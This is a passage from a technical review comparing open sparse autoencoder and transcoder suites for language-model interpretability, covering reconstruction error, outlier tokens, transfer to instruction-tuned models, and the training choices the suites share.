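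In Gemma Scope 2's middle layer, increasing the number of active latents (L0) lowered the normalized error more than increasing the width did. With 16,384 latents, raising L0 from about 21 to 61 lowered the error from 0.166 to 0.124. Quadrupling the width at the higher L0 lowered it only to 0.113.

The Qwen-Scope results depend heavily on whether the 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations are included. The Qwen team left these tokens out of training. When Delisle and Tan included them, the normalized error at layer 7 rose from 0.24 to 1.02, slightly worse than always predicting the mean. At layer 18 it fell from 0.33 to 0.23 because the SAE reproduced the few enormous activations well enough to improve the average, although it was no better on ordinary text.

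Low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that the active latents reflect human concepts. In their study of Gemma 3 270M, Bolik and colleagues also measured the overlap between the latents active for a category name and those active for an example of that category. This overlap had almost no correlation with human ratings of how typical the example is, such as how typical a robin or a penguin is as a bird. The model's raw activations didn't match these ratings either, so the mismatch may come from the model rather than the SAEs.

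### From base models to fine-tuned ones

Most of the released SAEs were trained on base models, which have learned only to predict text. Chatbots use instruction-tuned versions, and a suite is more useful if its SAEs also work on those versions.

Lieberum and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on the base Gemma 2 9B also work on the instruction-tuned model, using 1,024 responses that the tuned model generated. Inserting the base-model SAEs raised the prediction loss almost as little as inserting SAEs trained on the tuned model, though the gap in normalized error was larger. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token.

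He et al. ran their base-model SAEs on about 4,000 conversations with the instruction-tuned Llama. The 131,072-latent SAE at layer 15 raised the prediction loss by 0.090, compared with 0.162 on the base model, but they caution that the chat data may be less sensitive to reconstruction errors. The SAEs transferred successfully at every layer except the last, where L0 or the prediction loss got noticeably worse.

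Prediction loss is a poor test of an SAE on user prompts, where inserting a base-model SAE sometimes lowered the instruction-tuned Gemma's loss. Instruction tuning trains a model to write good responses, not to predict what users will type, so the tuned model may already predict these prompts badly.

Base-model SAEs therefore seem adequate for studying abilities that a model had before fine-tuning, but they may miss features that fine-tuning added. Gemma Scope 2 addresses this by continuing to train the base-model SAEs on the tuned model's own responses to prompts from public chat datasets. Reusing the base-model SAEs speeds up training and makes it easier to compare latents before and after tuning.

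The Qwen3-Instruct SAE team trained its SAEs on activations from instruction-tuned models, but used educational web pages instead of conversations. The training data may therefore have included few of the activations that occur only in chats. The team did not compare these SAEs with SAEs trained on the base models.

### Doubts about the transcoders

In Gemma Scope, transcoders harmed the model's predictions more than MLP-output SAEs with the same L0, the reverse of an earlier result on GPT-2 small. Gemma Scope 2 added transcoders with a skip connection, a learned linear map from the MLP block's input to its output, so the latents only have to reconstruct the nonlinear part. The skip connection lowered the reconstruction error for both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders.

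In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder latents are copies of single neurons. They examined 13 open transcoders, including some from Gemma Scope 2, and looked for latents whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely matched those of one neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models from 1B to 27B, these latents made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary and 58% to 83% of all activations.

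They also kept only the most active neurons on each token and trained a linear correction for the output. This method preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, but had higher reconstruction error. Transcoders were much better at representing specific word pairs. In a test with 1,500 pairs, the text that most strongly activated the chosen latent contained the right pair 76% of the time, while for neurons it almost never did. At an L0 between 10 and 100, Gemma Scope 2's transcoders also gave more complete accounts of the model's predictions than neurons did, but TopK transcoders did not. The findings don't carry over directly to residual-stream SAEs, because the residual stream has no neurons to copy.

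### Where practice has converged

None of the five suites uses an L1 penalty, and the four released after Gemma Scope all set the number of active latents directly. Every suite covers the residual stream, and most teams exclude outlier tokens from the training data.

The choice between TopK and JumpReLU remains open. Two Alibaba teams chose differently, though they worked at about the same time on closely related models. Target L0 values range from 10 to 160. The teams also prevent dead latents in different ways, apparently with success. The Qwen team used an auxiliary loss and reports negligible numbers of dead latents in almost all its SAEs, while He and colleagues managed without one. Most of these SAEs have an L0 of 50 or more and at most 262,144 latents, so their success is weak evidence about much wider or sparser ones.

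Only Gemma Scope 2 uses a Matryoshka loss, although by 2025 SAEBench had shown that this loss has a large effect on absorption. The extra computation needed for training may have discouraged the Qwen teams, but neither team gives a reason. To find out which choices matter, researchers would need to train SAEs with several of these recipes on one subject model, using the same width, L0 and number of tokens. Llama Scope and Qwen3-Instruct SAE are the easiest starting points because both used public text and open models.
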